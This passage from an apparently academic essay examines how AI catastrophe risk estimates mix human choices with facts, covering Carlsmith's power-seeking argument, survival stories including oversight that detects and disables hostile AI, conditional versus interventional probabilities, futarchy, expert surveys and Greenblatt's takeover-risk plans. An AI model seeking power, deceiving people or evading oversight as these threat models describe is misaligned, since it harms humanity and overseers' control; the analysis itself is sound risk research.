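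The remaining figures still include some human choices. A treaty that slowed scaling would lower the probability of premise 1, so a treaty body would need to split that premise too. Choices can be harder to separate when an argument has fewer premises. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The 20% covers everything that happens once people can build dangerous but attractive systems, including every decision to release or restrain them. Removing the human choices from that figure would mean estimating it again from scratch.

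People who reject Carlsmith's conclusion may disagree with him about facts, choices or values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mainly disputes the facts. The case for premises 3 and 4 relies on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the argument to work, AI systems would have to care so little about other things that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power. If Thorstad is right that nobody has shown this, assessors should lower their estimates on every pathway, whatever they expect governments to do.

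His evidence from existing systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of how a system would behave during a long task with nobody watching.

Premise 6 involves values as well as facts. As Thorstad notes, some philosophers hold that creating happy people who would otherwise never exist doesn't make the world better, and a philosopher with this view might deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. In the XLRM scheme, this disagreement is about measures. An assessor who multiplies by 95% includes a small allowance for moral uncertainty in a figure that looks entirely factual.

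### A ban on research as a survival story

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival instead of disaster. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive the development of AI over the next few thousand years:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
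- **Oversight:** some systems do have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these protections is enough to prevent doom, so doom requires all four to fail. P(doom) is therefore the product of four probabilities of failure, each assuming that the earlier protections have failed. Cappelen and colleagues count human extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives as doom. Their figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's because they cover a different outcome and a much longer period.

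They calculate P(doom) for several imaginary assessors. The last column below removes the ban from the product by setting its chance to zero. This assumes that the chance of technical barriers would be the same without a ban.

| Assessor | Chance of a ban if there are no technical barriers | P(doom) | P(doom) if there is no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
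| Alignment fan | 20% | 21.6% | 27.0% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The pessimist and the "cultural plateau fan" appear to be nearly 18 points apart. If there is no ban, the gap is less than 5 points, so about three-quarters of the original gap comes from their different expectations of governments. They almost agree about how dangerous AI would be without a ban, and would probably give similar advice to a government considering one.

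Cappelen and colleagues compare their calculation to four coin tosses, with humanity destroyed only if every coin lands tails. The comparison works for technical barriers, but governments acting together could decide to impose a ban, so they wouldn't have to leave it to chance.

However, they couldn't decide that it would work. If the table had a column for P(doom) with a ban, every entry would be zero, because Cappelen and colleagues define a cultural plateau as a ban that succeeds. They mention several reasons why a real ban might fail. The line between permitted and forbidden research could be fuzzy, inspectors would have to keep track of specialised chips, and none of the past restrictions they discuss has shaped a technology for a thousand years. The human choice is therefore whether to sign and enforce a ban, and whether the ban holds is partly a state of nature. If a treaty had a 60%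 chance of holding (an invented figure) and a failed treaty were no better than none, the cultural plateau fan would put the risk at 27% with a treaty and 68% without one.

Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the line between technical and cultural plateaus is blurred. AI progress might stall because funders lose interest or because researchers come to disapprove of it, and readers could classify such a stall as technical or cultural. The classification doesn't change P(doom), but it matters to a government, which can cut research funding but can't create a scientific barrier. Alignment and oversight also mix choice and fact, since both depend on how much people invest in them. Cappelen and colleagues expect developers who have a safe system to keep making it more powerful until it may no longer be safe.

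In another footnote, they suggest that people choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom conditional on that strategy. They don't calculate these probabilities, but the last column of the table shows that the published figures are enough to begin doing so.

### Whose choice it is

Whether something is a choice or a state of nature depends on who is deciding. A laboratory can delay its own system but not its rivals', so it has to treat their conduct as a state of nature. A national government can regulate every laboratory in its own country but none abroad. A treaty body with binding powers over all the major countries could treat the conduct of every large laboratory as a choice.

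How far a decision-maker can reduce the risk can depend heavily on whose choices it controls. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 4% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe (all figures invented). The total risk is 18.5%. If one laboratory cuts its own chance to 1%, the total falls only to 15.9%. If a treaty makes all five do the same, it falls to 4.9%. Giving the laboratory the 4.9% figure would greatly exaggerate what it could achieve alone, while giving the treaty body the 15.9% figure might lead it to conclude wrongly that safety measures hardly matter.

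The example assumes that rivals ignore what the laboratory does. Carlsmith describes a possible feedback loop in which one developer takes more risk to get ahead, its competitors follow, and the first then takes even more. In such a loop, rivals' conduct would depend on the laboratory's act, so it could no longer be a state in Savage's table. The laboratory can instead treat the way its rivals react as the state. "They will match any delay" and "they will release no matter what we do" are facts about the rivals that the laboratory can't choose, at least in the short run.

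Growiec and Prettner find that a benevolent social planner, an imaginary decision maker who acts for all of humanity, might refuse to develop transformative AI at all if the risk of extinction could not be reduced to zero. They also expect real companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that kept slower humans in charge would lose out to competitors. These claims are compatible, since the planner can choose whether transformative AI arrives and a single company can't. Growiec and Prettner write the risk of extinction after transformative AI arrives as p(doom|TAI). The planner can avoid this risk by refusing to develop the technology, but a company may face it whatever it does.

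### Whether deciders should predict their own choices

Savage's table has no probabilities for the decision maker's own acts, and some philosophers think adding them would be a mistake. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, agrees with Wolfgang Spohn that people who are deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their own options.

Levi treats a degree of belief as the fair price of a bet. Suppose the director of a laboratory would rather delay a release than go ahead, and she is offered a bet that pays $100 if she delays. She can accept the bet and then delay, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $100. If that price measures her degree of belief, she is certain that she will delay. But then going ahead is not a real possibility for her, and she has no decision left to make. The same reasoning applies whenever someone prefers one option to another,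 so rational people would never have an inferior option to reject. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice must be able to rule out options that people could really take, so he gives up the idea that people assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

He claims that if the director gave herself a 70% chance of delaying, the number would be useless to her, because she couldn't use it to work out which option is better. He doesn't say that she would contradict herself by giving it.

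Wlodek Rabinowicz criticises this reasoning in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). According to Levi, one of Rabinowicz's objections is that someone who doubts whether she will delay may be wary of paying for a bet on it. Levi replies that in his example she controls both the bet and the delay, so she cannot be in doubt about whether she will delay. If she didn't control the delay, he would agree that she could assign it a probability.

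Alan Hájek rejects the whole thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He rebuts many of the arguments for it, including the one about betting, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own acts. He also points out that if the thesis were true, anyone deliberating rationally would lack probabilities for the acts under consideration, which would cause trouble for the ratio definition of conditional probability. A government considering a ban could not define P(catastrophe | ban) as P(catastrophe and ban) / P(ban), because it would have no value for P(ban). This objection is serious for anyone who relies on the ratio, but it matters less to those who follow Popper and Rényi in taking conditional probability as basic, because they don't need P(ban).

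The dispute is partly about what the thesis means. Katia Vavova describes it as the view that people who are deliberating should ignore predictions of their own conduct. On that reading, a minister could believe that her government will probably break a promise, as long as she didn't treat the belief as a reason to break it. In a 2019 paper, Yang Liu and Huw Price propose what they call a valid core for the thesis.

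A panel that advises governments doesn't choose their policies, so even on Levi's view it may assign probabilities to what they will do. The difficulty arises when a government reads a figure that includes a forecast of its own decision. Suppose there are two governments, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if both restrict AI, 8% if only one does and 12% if neither does. The panel gives each government an independent 50% chance of imposing restrictions. (All of these figures are invented.) Its overall estimate is 7.5%, but different readers need different numbers:

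- Either government acting alone should compare 5% if it restricts AI with 10% if it doesn't. Both figures use the panel's forecast for the other government but not the forecast for itself.
- If the two governments negotiate together, they should compare 2% with 12% and ignore both forecasts.

On Levi's view, the 7.5% doesn't help either government make its decision. Hájek would allow a government to assign a probability to its own decision, and it might then use the 7.5% for other purposes, such as deciding how much to spend on emergency preparation. But it would still need to compare 5% with 10% when deciding whether to restrict AI. The dispute therefore makes little difference to which conditional figures the panel should provide.

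The number of figures is a bigger problem. Ten governments with two options each could act in 1,024 combinations, so the panel would have to group the governments, perhaps by reporting the risk if all those with large AI industries impose limits. Every grouping depends on assumptions about who can act together, and a government outside the group might find nothing in the report about its own options.

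Forecasting what governments will do may also be harder than forecasting a physical process. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell considers the possibility that even someone with full information about an agent and their situation can't always predict the agent's free choice. If that were true of governments, more data would not always improve the panel's forecasts.

Most governments also lack the control that Levi's argument assumes. A prime minister can sign a treaty, but her successors may withdraw from it, and her own officials may enforce it badly. She can reasonably assign probabilities to those things because she won't decide them. No one now in office can therefore choose "international limits until 2070". A government can choose to introduce limits this year and make them difficult to repeal, but an estimate of the risk if it does so has to include the chance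 that a later government will repeal them anyway.

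## Two meanings of "the risk if a policy is adopted"

"The risk if governments adopt strict regulation" can mean the probability of catastrophe in worlds where governments adopt it, which is an ordinary conditional probability. It can also mean the probability of catastrophe if someone intervened to put the regulation in place, which is an interventional probability. The two differ when governments adopt the policy for reasons related to the risk. This difference can make a policy that reduces the risk appear to increase it.

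### A regulation that halves the risk

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. All figures in this example are invented. Governments enact strict regulation with a probability of 80% if alignment is hard, because accidents give warning, and 20% if it is easy. Regulation halves the risk of catastrophe either way, from 30% to 15% if alignment is hard and from 2% to 1% if it is easy. A thousand worlds that matched these probabilities exactly would turn out as follows.

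| Kind of world | Number | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard, regulation | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Alignment hard, no regulation | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Alignment easy, regulation | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Alignment easy, no regulation | 400 | 8 | 2% |

Catastrophe occurs in 61 of the 500 regulated worlds (12.2%) and 38 of the 500 unregulated worlds (7.6%). The regulated worlds are more dangerous because alignment is hard in most of them.

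Now suppose someone imposes the regulation on all 1,000 worlds. Catastrophe follows in 75 of the 500 hard worlds and 5 of the 500 easy ones, so the risk is 8%. If they instead blocked regulation everywhere, the risk would be 16%. A government with no special information about alignment should compare 8% with 16% when choosing whether to regulate.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this distinction, the do-operator. P(catastrophe | regulation) is the probability after learning that regulation exists, and P(catastrophe | do(regulation)) is the probability after imposing it:

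P(catastrophe | regulation) = sum over states n of P(n | regulation) × P(catastrophe | regulation, n) = 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 1% = 12.2%

P(catastrophe | do(regulation)) = sum over states n of P(n) × P(catastrophe | regulation, n) = 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 1% = 8%

Only the weights on the states differ. In an influence diagram, do(regulation) means deleting every arrow that leads into regulation and keeping the rest. Accidents then have no influence on whether regulation exists, so its existence is no longer evidence about alignment. The rule for the laboratory's release decision also weighted the states by P(n), so it gave interventional probabilities, although its formula omitted the "do".

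The reversal doesn't require an extreme link between danger and regulation. If governments regulate with probability q when alignment is hard and 1 − q when it is easy, regulated worlds are more dangerous than unregulated ones whenever q is above about 69%.

Bias can also make a useless policy look good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk is 4% if the great powers trust each other and 16% if they don't, and that the two cases are equally likely. They sign a treaty 90% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second, but the treaty itself doesn't affect the risk. The risk is then 5.2% in worlds with a treaty and 14.8% in worlds without one, even though it would be 10% whether or not someone imposed the treaty.

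The 12.2% figure is right for an insurer who knows only that regulation has passed. It is also right for some legislators, if they compare it with the right alternative. Suppose governments regulate exactly when a serious accident happens. A legislature that has seen such an accident should think alignment 80% likely to be hard, which puts the risk at 12.2% with regulation and 24.4% without. For a legislature that has seen no accident, the figures are 3.8% and 7.6%. No legislature should compare 12.2% with 7.6%, because the first figure assumes an accident has happened and the second assumes none has.

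Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever choose an act because it would be good news. The standard cases are Newcomb problems. In the original, an excellent predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 is strong evidence that the million is there but can't cause it to be there. Price (2011) describes such problems as an apparent tension between two principles, choosing by causes and choosing by evidence. The choice is normally much easier for regulation. Once a legislature has taken account of what it knows about accidents, its own vote is little further evidence about alignment, so on either principle it should compare 12.2% with 24.4%.

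### Emissions and AI policies

Climate projections largely avoid the problem because the warming from a tonne of CO2 doesn't depend on why people emitted it. In Pearl's notation:

P(warming | emissions) ≈ P(warming | do(emissions))

The two sides could still come apart, since people may respond to how fast the planet warms. Suppose a high-emissions pathway would lead to 3.5°C of warming if climate sensitivity is low and 5.5°C if it is high, with equal chance. If people stayed on the pathway 80% of the time when sensitivity was low but only 20% when it was high, the worlds that followed it to the end would warm by 3.9°C on average. If someone imposed the pathway regardless, the average would be 4.5°C. (These figures are invented.)

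Climate modellers calculate the second kind of figure. They run the same emissions pathway through every model, whatever its climate sensitivity, and the newest pathways leave out climate damage. This removes the effect of warming on emissions, as the do-operator would.

Climate policies don't share this property. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) imagines a treaty that is meant to cut emissions but has no effect on them. If emissions rise, the climate changes in frightening ways and voters demand the treaty. So emissions are more likely to have risen in worlds with the treaty than in worlds without it. The IPCC's figures avoid this difficulty because they are conditional on emissions, but anyone who wants to know what a treaty would achieve still has to estimate its effect on emissions.

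An AI policy comes close to the emissions case if its adoption reveals little about how dangerous AI is or how careful people are. Limits on computing power probably come closest, at least for timelines. Developers who lose half their chips can do less training, whether the cause is an export ban or an earthquake. The effect on the risk of catastrophe is harder to isolate, because a government that restricts chips out of fear of AI will probably also inspect laboratories.

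Policies adopted for unrelated reasons are also fairly close to the emissions case. A court might restrict the use of copyrighted text for training, or a region short of electricity might refuse to connect new data centres. Neither event would be much evidence about alignment. Security rules are an intermediate case, because a government might impose them after a theft, which is evidence about the skill of thieves but not about whether AI systems are safe. Emergency bans and voluntary pauses are the furthest from emissions, since people are most likely to adopt them after something has gone wrong. A treaty is evidence of both alarm and trust, which bias the conditional figure in opposite directions.

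### The dispute over decision markets

Economists and bloggers have argued about this distinction for years in debates over decision markets, which use bets to choose policies. In *Decision Markets* (1999), Robin Hanson proposed using markets to estimate outcomes such as the crime rate given gun control. His slides *Conditional Markets* show how to get a conditional probability from two prices. Suppose, with invented prices, that a claim costs 6 cents if it pays $1 when the United States moves troops and a war follows, and 30 cents if it pays $1 when the United States moves troops. The implied chance of war given the troop movement is 6/30, or 20%. Traders can also bet directly on war given the troop movement, with all bets refunded if the troops don't move.

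Hanson later made this the basis of a system of government called futarchy. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) he suggests that voters should say what they want and speculators should say which policies would achieve it.

Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) objected that market prices are non-causal probabilities and could lead a futarchy to the wrong decision. Dynomight developed the objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* with a two-coin example. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B, because they will win if they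 find out that it always lands heads, and if they find out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market and arranged to reveal the nature of coin B a day before the market closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of coin B rose to 90%. The newsletter still calls the example artificial and compares it to gerrymandering, which is a reason to design elections carefully but not to abandon them.

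Hanson accepts that such markets estimate outcomes conditional on a decision, not the outcomes it would cause. In *Decision Selection Bias* he says the two differ only when the decision makers use information that the prices don't reflect. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he says the harm arises when new information appears after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes having the price determine the decision, or letting decision makers trade on what they know, and announcing the moment of decision just beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as an added option.

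These remedies suit a board that will vote next week on whether to dismiss its chief executive, but not most questions about AI policy. A forecaster who estimates today what would follow from regulation in 2035 faces the sequence that Hanson warns about, because years of accidents and test results will arrive before governments decide. We should expect something like the timely revelation about coin B to happen with AI, although the newsletter treats it as a contrivance.

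Hanson also writes in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that there is "no need to assess such a causal relation" between a policy and its results, since one should pick the option with the highest expected utility. This advice is sound if the expectations include everything the decider knows when she decides. But someone who applied it to the 12.2% and 7.6% figures would reject a regulation that halves the risk.

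*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that bias would persist even if prices made the decision. Its main example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Traders might believe that the market would approve such a waste only if the economy was strong. They would then pay more for bets conditional on approval, which would make approval more likely and confirm the belief.

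The article splits the gap between two conditional figures into what adoption reveals about the world and what adoption causes. In the regulation example, alignment is more often hard in regulated worlds, which makes them 16.8 points more dangerous. Regulation then lowers the risk by 12.2 points, leaving a misleading gap of 4.6 points. The split is useful, but the article's model assumes a correlation between approval and the state of the economy rather than deriving one from how traders behave. The model therefore shows how much harm belief in such a correlation would do, but not that markets would produce that belief.

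Its real-world evidence is also thin. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets on whether customers would like certain car features if Ford tested them, and prices for the less popular features were much too high. The article suggests that traders may have seen a test as a sign of hidden merit. But Ford later told the economists who studied these markets that it had never shown some of the features to customers and might have unwound those bets, which could explain the prices even if traders didn't reason this way.

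### Paying only for random decisions

Dynomight and Hanson agree that random decisions solve the problem in principle, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the state of the world. Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, which does less harm than randomly adopting bad ones. In the regulation example, this would help very little if bets paid out on every rejection, because the risk in unregulated worlds would rise only from 7.6% to 8.4%. If bets on "no regulation" counted only when the rejection was random, the risk would be 24.4%, which is the correct figure to compare with the 12.2%.

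*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes another version, in which deciders act at random 0.1% of the time and all bets are cancelled the rest of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends choosing the act that would be the best news.) Prices would then reflect causal effects, and deciders could use them the other 99.9% of the time. Traders would have little reason to research a bet that has a 99.9% chance of being cancelled, so the post proposes making the stakes a thousand times larger. A subsidy of $10 million that the sponsor almost always gets back costs $10,000 on average, and the post estimates that an insurer could cover it for about $10,010. Commenters reply that someone still has to tie up the money, and that the scheme works only for people who agree to act randomly. For example, a company that fears a lawsuit can't make its opponent decide at random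 whether to sue.

Buying influence may also be cheap when bets rarely settle. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* imagines a contractor that bids up the price of its own selection. If 1% of decisions are made at random between two options, the contractor's bets settle against it only 0.5% of the time. If officials follow the price in 80% of the other decisions, the contractor could risk almost 160 times the value of the contract and still break even. The defenders answer that larger subsidies would attract traders to bet against the contractor. Neither side offers an experiment that would resolve the disagreement.

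Changing the payouts is no substitute for randomising. Dynomight proves that if a market refunds bets whenever the final price is below a threshold, no payout rule based on the price paid, the final price and the outcome can always make traders bid their true beliefs. Two traders might agree completely about the cases in which the bets stand but disagree about those in which the market cancels them. They would expect the same payments and so bid the same amount, despite their different beliefs about the option. Similarly, if a panel scores forecasters only in worlds where governments regulate, their reward doesn't depend on what regulation would have done in other worlds, so they have no incentive to think about it.

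### Asking for the effect of a decision

A survey can make the same mistake without any betting. If it asks "What is the risk of catastrophe by 2070 if strict regulation is in force in 2035?", it will tend to get the answer 12.2%. To get the 8%, it can give a reason for the regulation: "Suppose governments enact this regulation next month for reasons unrelated to any new evidence about AI. What is the risk of catastrophe by 2070?" The drawback is that this scenario is less realistic, and few forecasters will have thought about it. The question also has to specify how well governments enforce the law, because a law passed without public alarm may get less money and weaker enforcement than the same law passed after an accident.

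Alternatively, the panel can ask forecasters for the separate probabilities and combine them itself. It would ask how likely alignment is to be hard, and then what the risk is with and without regulation, both if alignment is hard and if it isn't. This takes five questions instead of two, and the forecasters have to share a definition of "hard". If trust between the great powers also matters, the four risk questions become eight. The panel must also choose carefully which factors to hold fixed. Fixing the difficulty of alignment removes a bias, but fixing the number of accidents after the law passes would hide any benefit from preventing accidents.

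When a vote is about to happen, including its date in the question is often enough to separate the two meanings, as in "If the legislature passes this bill on 1 March, what is the risk?" Little news can arrive before the vote, but legislators may have seen confidential test results, in which case the bill's passage would still be evidence about the risk. Randomising the decision would remove this problem, but governments are unlikely to do that with AI regulation. A laboratory could randomise something smaller, such as which uses of a system it monitors most closely, and ask forecasters to predict the number of incidents, which would test their judgment about monitoring but not about catastrophe.

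Whichever wording the panel picks, it should ask about governments enacting a treaty rather than about an effective treaty being in force, because a treaty may work only in worlds where cheating is easy to detect. The panel could also ask the same people both kinds of question, though this would make the survey longer. In the regulation example, a careful forecaster would say 12.2% for regulation that turns out to be in force and 8% for regulation that governments impose for unrelated reasons. If she gave the same answer to both, the panel would need to ask whether she thinks danger has no influence on regulation or whether she read the two questions as the same.

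## AI risk estimates that state their conditions

Several groups have published estimates of AI risk and stated the assumptions behind each one. Some estimates assume a general increase in caution, while others assume a particular test score, a deal between the United States and China, or no restraint at all. The assumption largely determines who can use the estimate.

### Business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations"

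Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer a questionnaire, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure is based on the answers of between 34 and 163 people.

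For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. They did this once for business as usual and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The published likelihood of catastrophe is the average number of points the experts gave to the highest level, whose examples included more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses.

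Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five still exceeded 10% under pragmatic mitigations: the first three in the table below, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

| Risk, to 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
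| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Saeri and colleagues note that the higher risks may have fallen most because they started higher. But power centralisation started higher than competitive dynamics and fell less, so the starting level can't be the whole explanation. Competitive dynamics may have fallen further partly because racing is itself human conduct. Companies and governments that make real efforts to reduce the risks are already racing less, so the scenario already removes some of the risk it is supposed to test.

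The researchers deliberately described pragmatic mitigations in only one sentence, because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured licences for large AI systems and another a voluntary testing scheme. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work, so no government can treat the fall from 21.5% to 12% as the effect of a law it is considering.

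The drop in all 24 risk estimates is also unsurprising, because the same people rated both scenarios. Anyone who has just rated a world with no extra safeguards will naturally give a lower figure for one that has them, so the sizes of the drops are more informative than their direction.

Adding up the 18 risks would not give the overall probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs, and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. If we treat the panel's estimates as one person's, that probability can't be lower than the largest single estimate, 21.5%. If there were 18 independent risks of exactly 10% each, it would be 85%. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows. The study therefore doesn't provide a single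 number for P(catastrophe | business as usual) to use in the rule for overall estimates.

The levels may also be too high. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say the different thresholds make the estimates hard to compare. They also acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

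### A test score and a safeguard

A more specific condition lets other people check whether it holds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave an overall estimate first and then revised it for various things that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, might be able to do. The experts' median answers included these:

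| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about problems in laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Governments also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% is comparable to the 1.25% because both are conditional on the same AI capability, while the 1.5% is conditional on a different one. By these median estimates, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

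A legislator can't decide how much AI helps an amateur virologist, but she can vote for the screening law. The last two rows give her the risk with and without a package that includes that law. She would still need a separate figure for the law alone, because the package also includes working company protections against jailbreaks, which she can't ensure.

The 0.3% is an overall estimate, not the risk without AI, so it includes each expert's view of how likely AI is to reach these capabilities in time. Someone who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists could not consistently think a match more than 20% likely, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians need not obey this rule, because the median for each question may come from a different person. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

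An AI model reached that level in the months after the survey. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test as of April 2025. An expert who stood by her conditional figure should then have raised her estimate for 2028 to around 1.5%, even if her views on biology had not changed. If she had published only the 0.3%, her readers could not have made this correction themselves.

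The test score is a sign of danger rather than a cause of it, and a model trained specifically to pass the test might be of little use to an attacker. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, gives the same 1.5% for several other hypothetical capabilities, which suggests that the experts took each one as a sign of broad competence. The 1.5% is an ordinary conditional probability, as described in the last section. It suits someone who has just seen a test result and wants to know how worried to be. The figure with safeguards is useful only if it is interventional, because the legislator wants to know what the safeguards would do.

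Active Site has since run a randomised trial, using models from mid-2025, of how much LLMs improve people's laboratory skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that this chance would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. In the earlier study, forecasters put the risk five times higher if AI matched the virologists' test score. The two multiples start from different estimates, so they don't show that forecasters consider a test score more alarming than practical skill.

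The institute's figures look smaller than the Delphi figures partly because they cover a single year. A risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years if it stays constant. The Delphi experts' 21% is still three times as high, but it covers cyberattacks as well as weapons, and it counts any event that costs more than $100 billion.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* takes this approach further and aims to state the risk from an LLM of any given capability. Experts estimate the inputs to a model of how an attack might unfold, such as how often people attempt it and how likely each step is to succeed, rather than estimating the chance of disaster directly. They do this for several levels of performance on a benchmark, so that anyone who knows a new LLM's score can look up the risk. The researchers also run a simulated Delphi study in which LLMs act as the experts.

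A benchmark score would then partly serve the same purpose as radiative forcing in climate projections, as a measured quantity that connects human decisions to harm. The connection is much weaker, though, because the experts have to infer from success on one task what else the system can do and which of those abilities would help an attacker. Two systems with the same score can also have very different safeguards.

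### From political will to named plans

A government deciding how to respond to AI needs risk estimates conditional on its own policies. Greenblatt (2025) comes closer to providing these in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, where he estimates the risk of an AI takeover under five plans that require less and less political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. His estimate rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

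The elevenfold difference in Greenblatt's figures measures the effect of political will only if he imagined the same technology, and equally able people, under every plan. Otherwise, it may partly reflect whatever led governments to cooperate, such as alarming technology or unusual competence.

He concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, even though Plan A is by far the safest. This advice depends on how likely each plan is and how much more work would improve it, as well as on the conditional risks. As an invented example, suppose extra safety research would cut the risk under any plan by a tenth. If Plan D had a 40% chance of happening and a 50% risk, the research would lower the overall risk by 2 percentage points through its effect on Plan D. If Plan A had a 5% chance and a 10% risk, the reduction through Plan A would be 0.05 points. Someone whose job is to persuade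 governments to cooperate could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same risks.

Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the story, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have reason to. The story therefore treats American decisions as assumptions and Chinese ones as predictions. That is the right division for an American president, who can offer China a deal but can't choose its reply.

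Eli Lifland, another of the story's authors, compares the recommended Plan A with the alternatives in a supplement. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces the supplement's figures, which are conditional on someone attempting each plan from early 2029. The table below converts Lifland's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI into the risk of one. The last column is the range of odds that five of the authors, including Lifland and Greenblatt, give for each plan actually happening.

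| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown agreed with China | about 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | about 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation and export controls | about 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
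| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

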